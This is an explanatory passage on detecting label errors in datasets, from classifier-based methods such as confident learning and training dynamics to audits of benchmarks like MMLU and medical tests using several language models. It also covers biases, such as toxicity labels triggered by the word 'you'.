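The probabilities should come from a model that did not train on the item, because a model that trains for long enough memorises wrong labels and then gives them a high probability. Cross-validation avoids this. For the invented dataset, the builder could split the 1,000 reports into ten parts, train a model on nine, and use it to classify the remaining 100. Repeating this ten times, with a different part left out each time, gives every report a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

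Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, measured the effect of skipping this step. They ranked IMDB film reviews by penalty and calculated recall, the share of known wrong labels that were in the top 10% of the list. Recall fell by 62 points when they trained a single model on all the reviews and then used it to classify the same reviews. It fell by 40 points on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and by 7 points on ATIS, a set of travel enquiries.

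Cross-validation can miss wrong labels when a dataset contains near-copies of the same text. If two users paste the same text into an issue tracker and both choose the wrong label, the model may train on one copy and then give the other the same wrong label. In the scanned pages that Larson and Leach audited, 35.2% of the test set had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The builder can prevent the problem by keeping all copies of a text in the same cross-validation part.

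### Ranking labels by penalty

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a language model on the training set, calculated the penalty for each recorded label in a separate set, and sorted the items by penalty, largest first. People then check the list from the top for as long as time allows. A second version averages the probabilities of three models before calculating the penalty.

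Testing such a method requires labels that are known to be wrong. Researchers often create them by changing labels at random, but Chong and colleagues took them from crowd workers' actual answers, in three ways:

- Dissenting label: replace the final label of randomly chosen items with an answer from an annotator who disagreed with it.
- Dissenting worker: pick an annotator at random and use all of that person's answers that differ from the final labels. Repeat with other annotators until the noise rate is high enough.
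- Crowd majority: where the crowd's majority answer differs from an expert's label, use the crowd's answer.

They applied all three to TweetNLP, a set of tweets in which experts had labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on. Random errors in the training data hardly affected the model's true accuracy, even at high noise rates. Errors made by people lowered it steadily, because they depend on the text and the model can learn them. About 20% of the crowd's majority labels were wrong, so a perfect model would have agreed with about 80% of them. The fine-tuned model agreed with 89.3% of the crowd's test labels but only 82.0% of the experts' labels.

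The next table shows how often a flagged label was wrong when the method averaged three models. In the first three rows, the researchers flagged as many labels as there were errors, so precision and recall are equal.

| Dataset | Source of the wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TweetNLP-5 | Mostly dissenting workers | 5% | 66% |
| SNLI-5 (sentence inference) | Mostly minority votes | 5% | 46% |
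| TweetNLP-M | Crowd majority | 20% | 48% |
| IMDB (1,310 flags) | Already in the dataset | Unknown | 69% |
| Amazon Reviews (1,000 flags) | Already in the dataset | Unknown | 66% |

The SNLI-5 figure may be too low because some of the labels it counts as errors are probably right. Most of them lost a three-to-two vote, and when Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each such item, the majority label changed for a quarter of the items. The IMDB figure is probably too high. Five crowd workers checked each flagged review, and a majority chose a different label for only 328 of the 1,310 (25%). For another 581, no answer won a majority, so many of those reviews may be ambiguous.

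### Confident learning

A large penalty can mean different things in different categories, because a model may be more confident about some categories than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, handle this by giving each category its own threshold. Their method has five steps:

1. Use cross-validation to get the model's probabilities for every item.
2. For each category, take the items labelled with it and average the probabilities that the model gives to that category. This average is the category's threshold.
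3. Count each item under the category whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, use the most probable one. If none does, leave the item out.
4. Make a table of recorded labels against these counted categories, and flag the items for which the two differ.
5. Scale up each row to the number of items with that label, and divide by the size of the dataset. This gives the estimated joint table, which is the share of items with each combination of recorded label and correct category.

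Take the invented dataset, with the errors spread evenly within each category, and suppose that the model has learned exactly how often each kind of report has each label. It gives every bug a 95% probability of "bug" and every non-bug a 20% probability. The 500 reports labelled "bug" are 380 bugs and 120 non-bugs, so the threshold for "bug" is (380 × 0.95 + 120 × 0.20) / 500 = 0.77. The threshold for "not bug" is (480 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.05) / 500, which is also 0.77. Every bug passes the first threshold with 0.95, and every non-bug passes the second with 0.80:

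| Recorded label | Counted as "bug" | Counted as "not bug" |
|---|---:|---:|
| "bug" | 380 | 120 |
| "not bug" | 20 | 480 |

This matches the true table, and the method flags all 140 wrong labels and nothing else. In practice, a model's probabilities vary from one report to the next, so the method will miss some errors and flag some correct labels.

The thresholds matter most for rare categories. If a model gives messages labelled "spam" an average probability of being spam of only 35%, the threshold for "spam" is 35%. A message labelled "not spam" with a 40% probability of being spam can then count as spam, even though the model gives "not spam" a higher probability.

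Northcutt and colleagues proved that their method finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. The proof assumes that errors depend only on the correct category, not on the text. According to MIT's lecture slides *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), it also requires that items in each category get the correct label more often than any other.

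The method's results also depend on the classifier. Northcutt and colleagues ran it on Amazon reviews with a simple classifier that averages word representations. Many of the labels it flagged were wrong, such as one-star ratings on reviews whose writers loved the product. But the classifier also suggested five stars for the one-star review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", because it couldn't detect sarcasm.

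Chong and colleagues found that confident learning with a simple classifier had a precision of 41% on IMDB and 51% on Amazon Reviews, well below the precision of ranking by penalty. Most of the difference came from the classifier. When they applied confident learning to the probabilities of their own language models, it flagged 316 IMDB reviews, almost exactly the 316 with the largest penalties. On Amazon Reviews, it did slightly worse than the penalty ranking. Among the 13 language models they tried, those with the lowest average penalty on held-out data were also the best at finding errors. Choosing a better classifier therefore seems to matter more than choosing between these two ways of using its probabilities.

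The 2021 audit of ten test sets used confident learning to choose items for crowd workers to check. The workers who checked reviews spent an average of at most five seconds on each one, and their agreement with one another was close to chance. With screened workers, the number of flagged reviews that counted as errors fell from 725 to 541 for IMDB and from 732 to about 510 for Amazon. The estimated error rates would fall from 2.9% to about 2.2% for IMDB and from 3.9% to about 2.7% for Amazon.

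### Training dynamics

A model's predictions during training can also reveal wrong labels. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability that a model gives to an item's recorded label after each epoch, or pass through the training data. They then calculate two numbers. Confidence is the average of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. Three invented reports show the main patterns:

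| Report | Probability of the recorded label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 70%, 90%, 95%, 97%, 98% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 10%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 20%, 80%, 30%, 90%, 40% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Report A is easy to learn. The model almost never accepts the label of report B, which may be wrong. Its prediction for report C keeps changing, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call such items "ambiguous". They mean ambiguous to the model, and people may still see only one defensible category. On sentence inference items with five human labels, agreement between annotators was closely related to confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement. An item with low confidence can therefore be mislabelled or open to dispute.

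To test whether low confidence reveals errors, the researchers reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which one of two options fills a blank. After they retrained the model, a rule based on confidence alone separated the reversed labels from the others perfectly, while a rule based on variability did much worse. The test was easy because they had reversed only labels that were easy for the model to learn.

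They then applied the confidence rule to the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande items and about 15,000 of 500,000 items in SNLI, the sentence inference dataset. Two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande items to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

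If the 4% rate holds for all the unflagged SNLI items, about 19,000 of them have the same problems, compared with about 11,000 of the flagged ones. The estimate is rough, since 4% of the sample is only two items, but it suggests that accurate flags can still miss most of the doubtful labels.

### Which method works best

Klie and colleagues compared 18 methods for finding wrong labels on nine English text datasets. Three of the datasets, ATIS, SST and IMDB, are for classifying whole texts. The researchers added 5% random errors to ATIS and SST, while the errors in IMDB were real. The table gives F1 for methods that give a yes-or-no answer and average precision for methods that rank the labels, so scores for the two kinds of method can't be compared. Average precision is 1 if every wrong label is ranked above every correct one.

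| Method | Measure | ATIS | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag every label that differs from the model's answer | F1 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Confident learning | F1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Rank by penalty | Average precision | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Rank by confidence during training | Average precision | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Combine several rankings | Average precision | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

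The choice of dataset made more difference than the choice of method. Random errors were generally easier to find than real ones, but those in SST were hard to find too. The model disagreed with at least 19% of the SST labels, although only 4.9% were wrong, so at most about a quarter of the disagreements revealed an error. The simplest rule, flagging every disagreement, had the best average F1 over the nine datasets.

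The IMDB results may favour confident learning, because the test counts a label as wrong only if confident learning had flagged it and crowd workers had confirmed the error. Finding any other error would lower a method's score.

A different method came first in a second comparison, *AQuA* by Goswami, Sanil and colleagues. It tested four methods on images, text, time series and tables, with errors added at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. The best method, SimiFeat, compares an item's label with those of the most similar items and does not need a classifier trained on the dataset. Confident learning came last. On IMDB reviews with random errors, SimiFeat scored 78.5 and confident learning 58.4.

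Those scores are weighted F1, which also gives credit for leaving correct labels alone, so a method that flagged nothing would average about 76 over the three noise rates. SimiFeat did only slightly better than that, and confident learning did worse because it flagged many correct labels. Goswami and colleagues also found that removing the flagged items made little difference to the classifiers they trained afterwards.

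*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), the most recent of these comparisons, covers images and tabular data but no text. It found no method that was best in every setting. The most reliable method averages the model's probabilities over all epochs and compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels. With two categories, this ranks examples in the same order as the confidence measure from training dynamics.

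They also found that predictions for unseen items consistently helped only with confident learning. Klie and colleagues did see large losses without cross-validation, but those came mostly from using a fully trained model. An average over all epochs includes predictions from early in training, before the model has memorised many wrong labels. Anyone who can't do ten training runs can therefore record the probabilities at each epoch of one run and average them instead.

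### Why most flags can be false

The precision of a method also depends on how many labels are wrong in the first place. Suppose a detector flags 200 labels in the invented dataset, and 100 of them are among the 140 wrong ones. It has found 71% of the errors, and its precision is 50%. It has also flagged 100 of the 860 correct labels, or 11.6%. If it keeps the same two rates on cleaner datasets, its precision falls sharply:

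| Wrong labels in 1,000 | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 140 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 60 | 43 | 109 | 28% |
| 20 | 14 | 114 | 11% |

In the last row, checking every flag means reading 128 reports to find 14 errors. Reading 128 reports at random would reveal about three errors. But if the builder deleted or changed every flagged label without checking, 114 of the 128 decisions would be mistakes. The detector would probably do somewhat better in practice, because a model trained on cleaner labels makes fewer mistakes. To reach 50% precision with 20 wrong labels, it could flag only 1.5% of the correct ones.

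The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the noise rate. The detector flags 20% of the labels in the first row, where the noise rate is 14%, and 13% in the last row, where it is 2%. To estimate the rate, the builder needs to check a random sample that includes unflagged labels.

### Errors that the classifier has learned

All these methods work best when wrong labels are exceptions. In the other version of the invented dataset, people label half of the 200 feature requests "bug". A model that has learned the frequencies gives each feature request a 50% probability of being a bug, so the penalty is 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong. Ranking by penalty therefore can't separate the 100 wrong labels from the 100 right ones. The top of the list still looks excellent, because it consists of the 40 scattered errors among bugs and other non-bugs, each with a penalty of 3.00.

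Confident learning does no better. The thresholds for both categories are now 0.82, and no feature request has a predicted probability that high for either category, so the method leaves out all 200. It flags only the 40 scattered errors. After scaling up the rows, it estimates a noise rate of 5%, although the true rate is still 14%. The transition matrix is the same as in the version where it found all 140 errors.

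If 60% of feature requests had the label "bug", the wrong labels would have a penalty of 0.51 and the right ones 0.92. The ranking would then put the right labels first, and people would spend their time checking those.

The experiments with human errors show the same weakness. Chong and colleagues corrected the labels at the top of their ranking in the validation and test sets, then compared a model's accuracy on the corrected labels with its true accuracy. On TweetNLP-5, where the errors came mostly from individual workers, the corrections raised measured accuracy from 89.3% to 92.9%, close to the true 93.0%. On TweetNLP-M, where most of the crowd had made the same mistake, they lowered measured accuracy only from 89.3% to 88.5%, while the true accuracy was 82.0%.

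Larson and Leach counted about 10.5% of the labels on the scanned pages as wrong, but the model with the best published score disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels, so flagging its disagreements would find at most about one in nine of the errors. Cross-validation doesn't help in such cases, because the same kind of error is in every part of the data.

Klie and colleagues examined 293 errors in CoNLL-2003, a dataset of names in news text. Many were inconsistencies. For example, a place name that refers to a sports team might have the label "location" in one article and "organisation" in another. Among the errors of medium difficulty, flagging every disagreement with the model found 82% of the plain mistakes but only 31% of the inconsistencies. Two methods that compare the labels of identical words found 63% of the inconsistencies and none of the plain mistakes. These methods suit names,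 which recur in the same form, but are less useful for labels on whole texts, since few texts in a dataset are identical.

People can find errors that the classifier has learned by checking a random sample of labels against the written definitions. In the second version of the invented dataset, about 20 of 100 randomly chosen "bug" labels would be on feature requests, enough to reveal the pattern. A model that wasn't trained on these labels may also flag the wrong ones, because it hasn't learned the reporters' habit.

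## Finding wrong labels with language models

A large language model can classify a text from written instructions, without any training on the dataset, so it can flag label errors that a classifier trained on those labels would repeat.

### Relabelling with several models

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write a prompt that contains the category definitions and the text, but not the recorded label.
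2. Give every item to several models, with several versions of the prompt, and record the probability of each category in each run.
3. Average the probabilities. The category with the highest average is the group's answer, and the average is its confidence.
4. Flag the item if the group's answer differs from the recorded label and its confidence is above a chosen threshold.
5. Have people check the flagged labels.

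Suppose a report in the invented dataset asks for a dark mode and has the label "bug". Four models put the probability of "not bug" at 99%, 97%, 90% and 62%. The average is 87%, so the builder would flag the report at a threshold of 80% but not at 95%.

How well a language model finds wrong labels depends heavily on the definitions in its prompt. If the prompt includes the sentence "a request for new functionality is not a bug", the model could flag all the mislabelled feature requests in the invented dataset. Without that sentence, it may use the everyday meaning of "bug", as the reporters did.

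Researchers at Stanford AI Lab divide the work on test questions in a similar way. A model sorts suspect questions by type of fault and writes a short justification for each, and experts then review its judgments.

### Errors in four factual-consistency datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested the procedure on four datasets from the TRUE collection. Each item pairs a source text with a short generated text, and the label records whether the generated text is consistent with the source. They gave 160 items from each dataset to GPT-4, PaLM2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with four prompts per model.

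In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text is "She is the nominee in 2016". The recorded label was "inconsistent", but the models' average probability for "consistent" was 98%, and the experts judged the text consistent.

Two of the researchers acted as the experts. They relabelled the items where the models disagreed with the recorded label, in random order and without seeing either label, and then discussed their differences.

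| Dataset | Type of text | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The lower bounds allow for the small samples. They don't allow for wrong labels that the models accepted, because nobody checked those.

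Overall, the recorded label was wrong in fewer than half of the disagreements, so changing every disputed label to the models' answer would have made more labels wrong than it corrected. But when the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. A dataset builder with little time can check only these high-confidence disagreements, but will miss errors where the models were less sure.

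The trend was the same on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that both crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the crowd's ratings as the labels and the experts' as the truth, and considered only ratings that differed from the models' by more than one point. On both collections, adding models and prompts also made the method better at finding errors and its results more consistent.

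### Agreement among experts, crowd workers and models

Nahum and colleagues also compared three sources of labels, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators. They hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item.

| Annotators | Kappa, all items they labelled | Kappa, disputed items only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two experts, before discussion | | 0.49 |
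| Two experts, after discussion | | 0.85 |
| Three crowd workers per item | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PaLM2, four prompts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, four prompts | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, four prompts | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| The four models with one another | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4 and PaLM2 approach expert agreement, but these kappas measure different things. GPT-4's 0.71 is its agreement with itself under four wordings, so a model that made the same mistake every time would score 1. The experts' 0.85 was measured after they had discussed their differences. The closest comparison is the agreement between annotators who worked separately on the disputed items, which was 0.49 for the experts and 0.39 for the four models.

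The crowd workers' kappa of 0.07 is barely better than chance, even though the researchers read the workers' required explanations and rejected careless work. But they deliberately hired workers with minimal qualifications and no training, so the result is weak evidence about screened workers such as those who labelled ChaosNLI. Workers with more experience on the task did better, though still worse than the models. The models have a clearer advantage in cost, since Nahum and colleagues estimate that model labels are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human labels.

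### Flipping or dropping flagged training labels

Checking the corrections is optional for training data, because a few mistakes in them may do less harm than the original errors. Nahum and colleagues skipped this check on the items not used for testing, up to about 840 per dataset. They flagged labels by the models' confidence alone, then either flipped each flagged label to the models' answer or dropped the item. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a fairly small language model, and a version of it already trained on sentence inference.

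At high confidence thresholds, flipping labels and dropping items both produced better models than the original labels did, by up to 4%, and flipping worked better than dropping. As a control, the researchers flipped or dropped the same number of items at random. This brought no such gain, and random flipping did more harm than random dropping.

The difference comes from how many of the flagged labels are wrong. Suppose the models flag 100 labels and 70 are wrong. Flipping all 100 raises the number of right labels from 30 to 70. Dropping them removes the 70 wrong labels but also the 30 right ones. Flipping 100 random labels from a dataset with 13% errors would, on average, make 13 right and 87 wrong.

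The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because the researchers scored the fine-tuned models on test labels that the models used to flip the training labels had also helped to correct. If those models share a mistaken habit, a model fine-tuned on the flipped labels would learn it and score higher for repeating it.

### New rankings on the corrected labels

Nahum and colleagues then evaluated nine models on both the original and the corrected test labels. They ranked the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

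| Model | Rank, original | Rank, corrected | ROC AUC, original | ROC AUC, corrected | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 73% | 83% |
| DeBERTa-v3 with inference training | 1 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 87% | 87% |
| PaLM2 | 6 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 52% | 55% |
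| DeBERTa-v3 | 2 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 76% | 73% |

On the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third place to first by ROC AUC, and plain DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth. All seven prompted language models scored higher, while the two fine-tuned models scored lower. This resembles the result for scanned pages, where LayoutLMv3 had learned wrong labels that prompted models had never seen. By accuracy, though, DeBERTa-v3 with inference training still leads GPT-4 by four points.

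The corrected labels also favour the prompted models. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it. If the models and the original annotator made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed in the test set, and the models' wrong answer counted as correct.

### How one-sided checking inflates a score

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 items in two categories, and 80 of the items are mislabelled. A model gives the correct category for 900 items, so its true accuracy is 90%. It gives the correct category for 60 of the mislabelled items and the wrong label for the other 20.

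| | Model agrees with the label | Model disagrees with the label | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label is right | 840 | 80 | 920 |
| Label is wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The model's measured accuracy is 86%. People check all 140 disagreements and make no mistakes. They correct 60 labels, so the model now matches 920 of the 1,000 labels and its score rises to 92%. Its true accuracy is 90%, because 20 of those matches are errors that the model shares with the labels, and checking only the disagreements doesn't find them.

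When reviewers check only the items where a model's answer differs from the label, their corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it, because the items it was marked right on keep their labels.

The check also favours that model over others. Suppose another model is right on all 80 mislabelled items and wrong on 100 of the others, so its true accuracy is also 90%. It matches 820 labels before the check and 880 after it. The two models are equally accurate, but after the check the first scores 92% and the second 88%.

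Nahum and colleagues left more than 400 of their 640 test labels unchecked. If 5% of those were wrong and GPT-4 had given the same wrong labels, its measured accuracy would be about three points too high. That is enough to cast doubt on small differences, such as GPT-4's 0.02 lead in ROC AUC, but not to explain its whole gain of ten points, which would require GPT-4 to have matched wrong labels on about 15% of the unchecked examples. GPT-4o was not used to choose which labels the experts checked, and it gained nearly as much.

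The researchers argue that if the models had seen the datasets during their original training, errors would only be harder to find. That is true of the error count, but a model that had memorised wrong labels would also get credit for them in the ranking.

### Sampling the items on which everyone agrees

People can estimate the number of shared errors by checking a random sample of the agreed items. In the example, 20 of the 860 agreed labels are wrong, or 2.3%, so a check of 200 would find four or five errors on average. If it finds five, the estimate is 5 / 200 × 860, or about 22 wrong labels among the agreed items, and the model's estimated accuracy falls from 92% to just under 90%.

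Five errors in 200 are consistent with an error rate from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts the true accuracy between about 87% and 91%, below 92%. A sample of 100 would be too small, because it would have about an 8% chance of containing no errors.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an automatic checker that accepted 14,274 claims about heart treatment as faithful to the official guidelines. An expert reviewed 100 of them blind and found five wrong, including one that gave a threshold as 175 heartbeats per minute instead of 170. The researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452, with a range from 95 to 963.

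The sample included extra claims that a second model had disputed, and the results were weighted to allow for this. Of the disputed claims, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. Checking more of the disputed claims therefore finds more errors for the same effort. The undisputed claims still need some checks, because they are far more numerous and two of the five errors were among them.

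### Twelve models against the MMLU answer key

Comparing the errors a model finds with those people found without a model's help shows how many the model misses. One list of errors found by people covers MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 academic subjects that developers use to test language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each subject by hand. They found wrong answer keys, such as an answer recorded as C where the source had B, and questions that lacked necessary context. The corrected subset is called MMLU-Redux.

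In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer to 69 questions, and that answer differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of those keys. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six unresolved.

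The answer key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose a different option. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase also adds to spending, cancelling the fall in net exports.

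Unanimous disagreement is thus excellent evidence that a key is wrong, but it missed most of the known errors. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 (40%) of them. If the models find the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 160 in total, or 3% of the questions. The real number could be higher, because errors that human reviewers notice are probably also easier for models to find.

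If every model must agree before a label is flagged, a label goes unflagged whenever one model's answer matches the key. A less strict rule would find more errors but also produce more false flags, which can be common because models often make the same mistakes. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored about 1,000 short answers, and each put between 154 and 169 of them on the wrong side of a pass mark. All three were wrong on 89 answers, compared with about four if their errors had been independent.

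Unanimous answers to hard questions can still be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in four medical tests. When all eight agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time in three of the tests, and 79% of the time in the fourth, which was meant for experts. These figures treat the answer key as correct, so faulty keys probably explain some of the errors, but they are unlikely to explain a rate as high as 79%.

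### A medical audit with a defender of the key

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical test sets, then used a second reviewer to remove false flags. There were 107 questions that all 12 models missed, and on 94 of them at least eight models chose the same wrong option. One was whether the Barthel index, a score for how well patients manage everyday activities, is an adequate measure of stroke patients' recovery on its own. The answer key had "yes", and all 12 models answered "no".

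The researchers then gave 612 of the questions to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It chose its own answer before judging the published key, without seeing the other models' answers or which group the question came from. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, examined every key the model flagged. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

| Group of questions | Audited | Flagged at first | Flag stood | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Question ambiguous or flawed |
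|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four best models disagree | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All 12 models wrong | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All 12 models right (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 upheld flags concern answer keys that are plainly wrong or out of date. The other 100 mostly concern ambiguous items, which a dataset builder should handle differently, for example by accepting two answers. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that two DeepSeek models were no longer tied.

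A reviewer that argues for the existing label can protect correct but surprising labels from hasty changes. In one audit done entirely by models, this defender overturned only 11 of 136 flags. Either most of the flags were justified, or the defender shared the auditor's biases. The researchers can't tell which because no clinician has checked the flags. They have published them for clinicians to review.

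The last row is a weak test of the agreed items, although it resembles the random sample that one-sided checking needs. Finding no errors in 60 questions is consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%, or some 70 of the 1,448 questions that all 12 models answered in line with the key. The auditor is also a language model, so it may well share a misconception that the 12 models have in common with a question's author.

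### Ordering the human work

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all" and "some". Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, without seeing the output of the models they later tested. They judged 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas wrong. Because people checked every item, these figures include errors that a model would have accepted. Formulas can also be wrong in many more ways than category labels can.

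The researchers then asked language models to judge each formula as right, wrong or doubtful, and to rewrite the formulas they did not accept. They simulated a reviewer who reads the doubtful items first, then the ones the model called wrong, and finally the accepted ones, correcting every error along the way. With Gemma 4 31B, the reviewer needed to read about 20% of the FOLIO items for 90% of the formulas to be right, compared with about 76% when reading the original dataset in random order. With the same method, about 5% was enough on MALLS.

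At least part of this gain must come from the model's rewrites, which replaced the disputed formulas before anyone read them, and not from the order of reading. At the start, 57.5% of the FOLIO formulas were right, so reaching 90% means repairing at least 32.5% of them. Reading 20% of them would not be enough, even if a reviewer read only wrong formulas.

Automatic rewriting is riskier when a dataset has few errors. On 213 formulas that were already correct, the models' changes reduced accuracy by up to 5%. Gemma marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. Brunello and colleagues advise checking this rate on a small sample before using the method on new data.

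Gemma accepted about half the items in each dataset, and more than 97% of those were right, so one-sided checking left few shared errors behind here. That is encouraging, but many of the errors were easy to recognise because they were slips in the formulas, such as missing brackets and misspelled symbols (10.5% of the FOLIO items). A model may be worse at noticing a misreading it would have made itself.

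Results with newer models also support using them to select items for people to check. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a sample of the professional tasks in *VADE* (2026), a dataset for AI agents. Each found all five problems that the experts had found, but also flagged tasks in which human reviewers confirmed no problem. The paper recommends using models as a first screen and having an expert check the tasks they flag.

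### Telling errors from legitimate variation

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tried to separate errors from defensible labels by having models do the work of the VariErr annotators, who explained their labels and later judged those explanations. Their method has two stages:

1. For each sentence pair and each of the three inference labels, a model writes every distinct explanation it can find for that label, or declines if there is none.
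2. The model scores each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it supports the label. A label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold.

They tested two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen on the 500 VariErr items. In the first stage, the models hardly ever declined to explain a label. Three of the four explained all three labels on every item, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87. The human annotators gave an average of 1.76 labels per item. A model's ability to justify a label is therefore almost no evidence that the label is defensible, so the second stage must separate the defensible labels from the wrong ones on its own.

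The scores in that stage depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. When each model scored its explanations one at a time, the average scores were between 0.71 and 0.85. When the prompt contained the explanations of all four models, the smaller Qwen model's average fell from 0.71 to 0.38 and the larger one's from 0.83 to 0.70. With a fixed threshold, the same label could be classified as an error in one setting and as valid in the other.

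With a threshold of about 0.8, the distribution of the remaining labels was generally closer to that of the 100 labels per item in ChaosNLI. Stricter thresholds began to remove valid labels. Zuo and colleagues also report that fine-tuning worked better when the labels rejected by models were removed than when those rejected by people were removed. This supports using the method to produce useful training data, but it doesn't establish that models identify the same errors as people, because a set of labels can have the right overall proportions and still be wrong about individual items. Choosing a threshold for a new dataset would also require some human labels.

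### Patterned errors in models' own labels

Adding more models doesn't help if they all have the same bias. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found such a bias in a study of 1.25 million comments on news articles, which crowd workers had rated for toxicity. They looked at comments that the crowd considered harmless and counted how often Claude Haiku 5.5 called them toxic:

| Harmless comments | Claude Haiku 5.5 | A single crowd worker |
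|---|---:|---:|
| No "you" in the comment | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more uses of "you" or similar words | 51% | 10% |

Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias. Even when Yue and Vance limited each model to flagging as many comments as the crowd had, every model flagged harmless comments with four or more words like "you" 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none.

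A builder who used these models to find toxic comments mislabelled "not toxic" would therefore collect many harmless replies that address someone directly. A majority vote would not remove these replies, because the models would agree with one another. If the builder changed the labels to "toxic" without checking the comments, a classifier trained on them would learn to treat "you" as a sign of toxicity.

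The bias can also create a pattern that isn't in the crowd's labels. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other. In the crowd's labels, the share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies, but in Haiku's labels it rises by 0.93. Replacing "you" with the third person in a sample of the comments removed about two thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to made the false rise larger.

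The language model that agrees best with people overall can still get a trend wrong. On a 5% sample, Haiku's ratings from 0 to 100 had a kappa of 0.31 with the crowd, compared with 0.26 for Gemma's labels. But toxicity rose with depth under Haiku's ratings, whereas it fell under both Gemma's labels and the crowd's.

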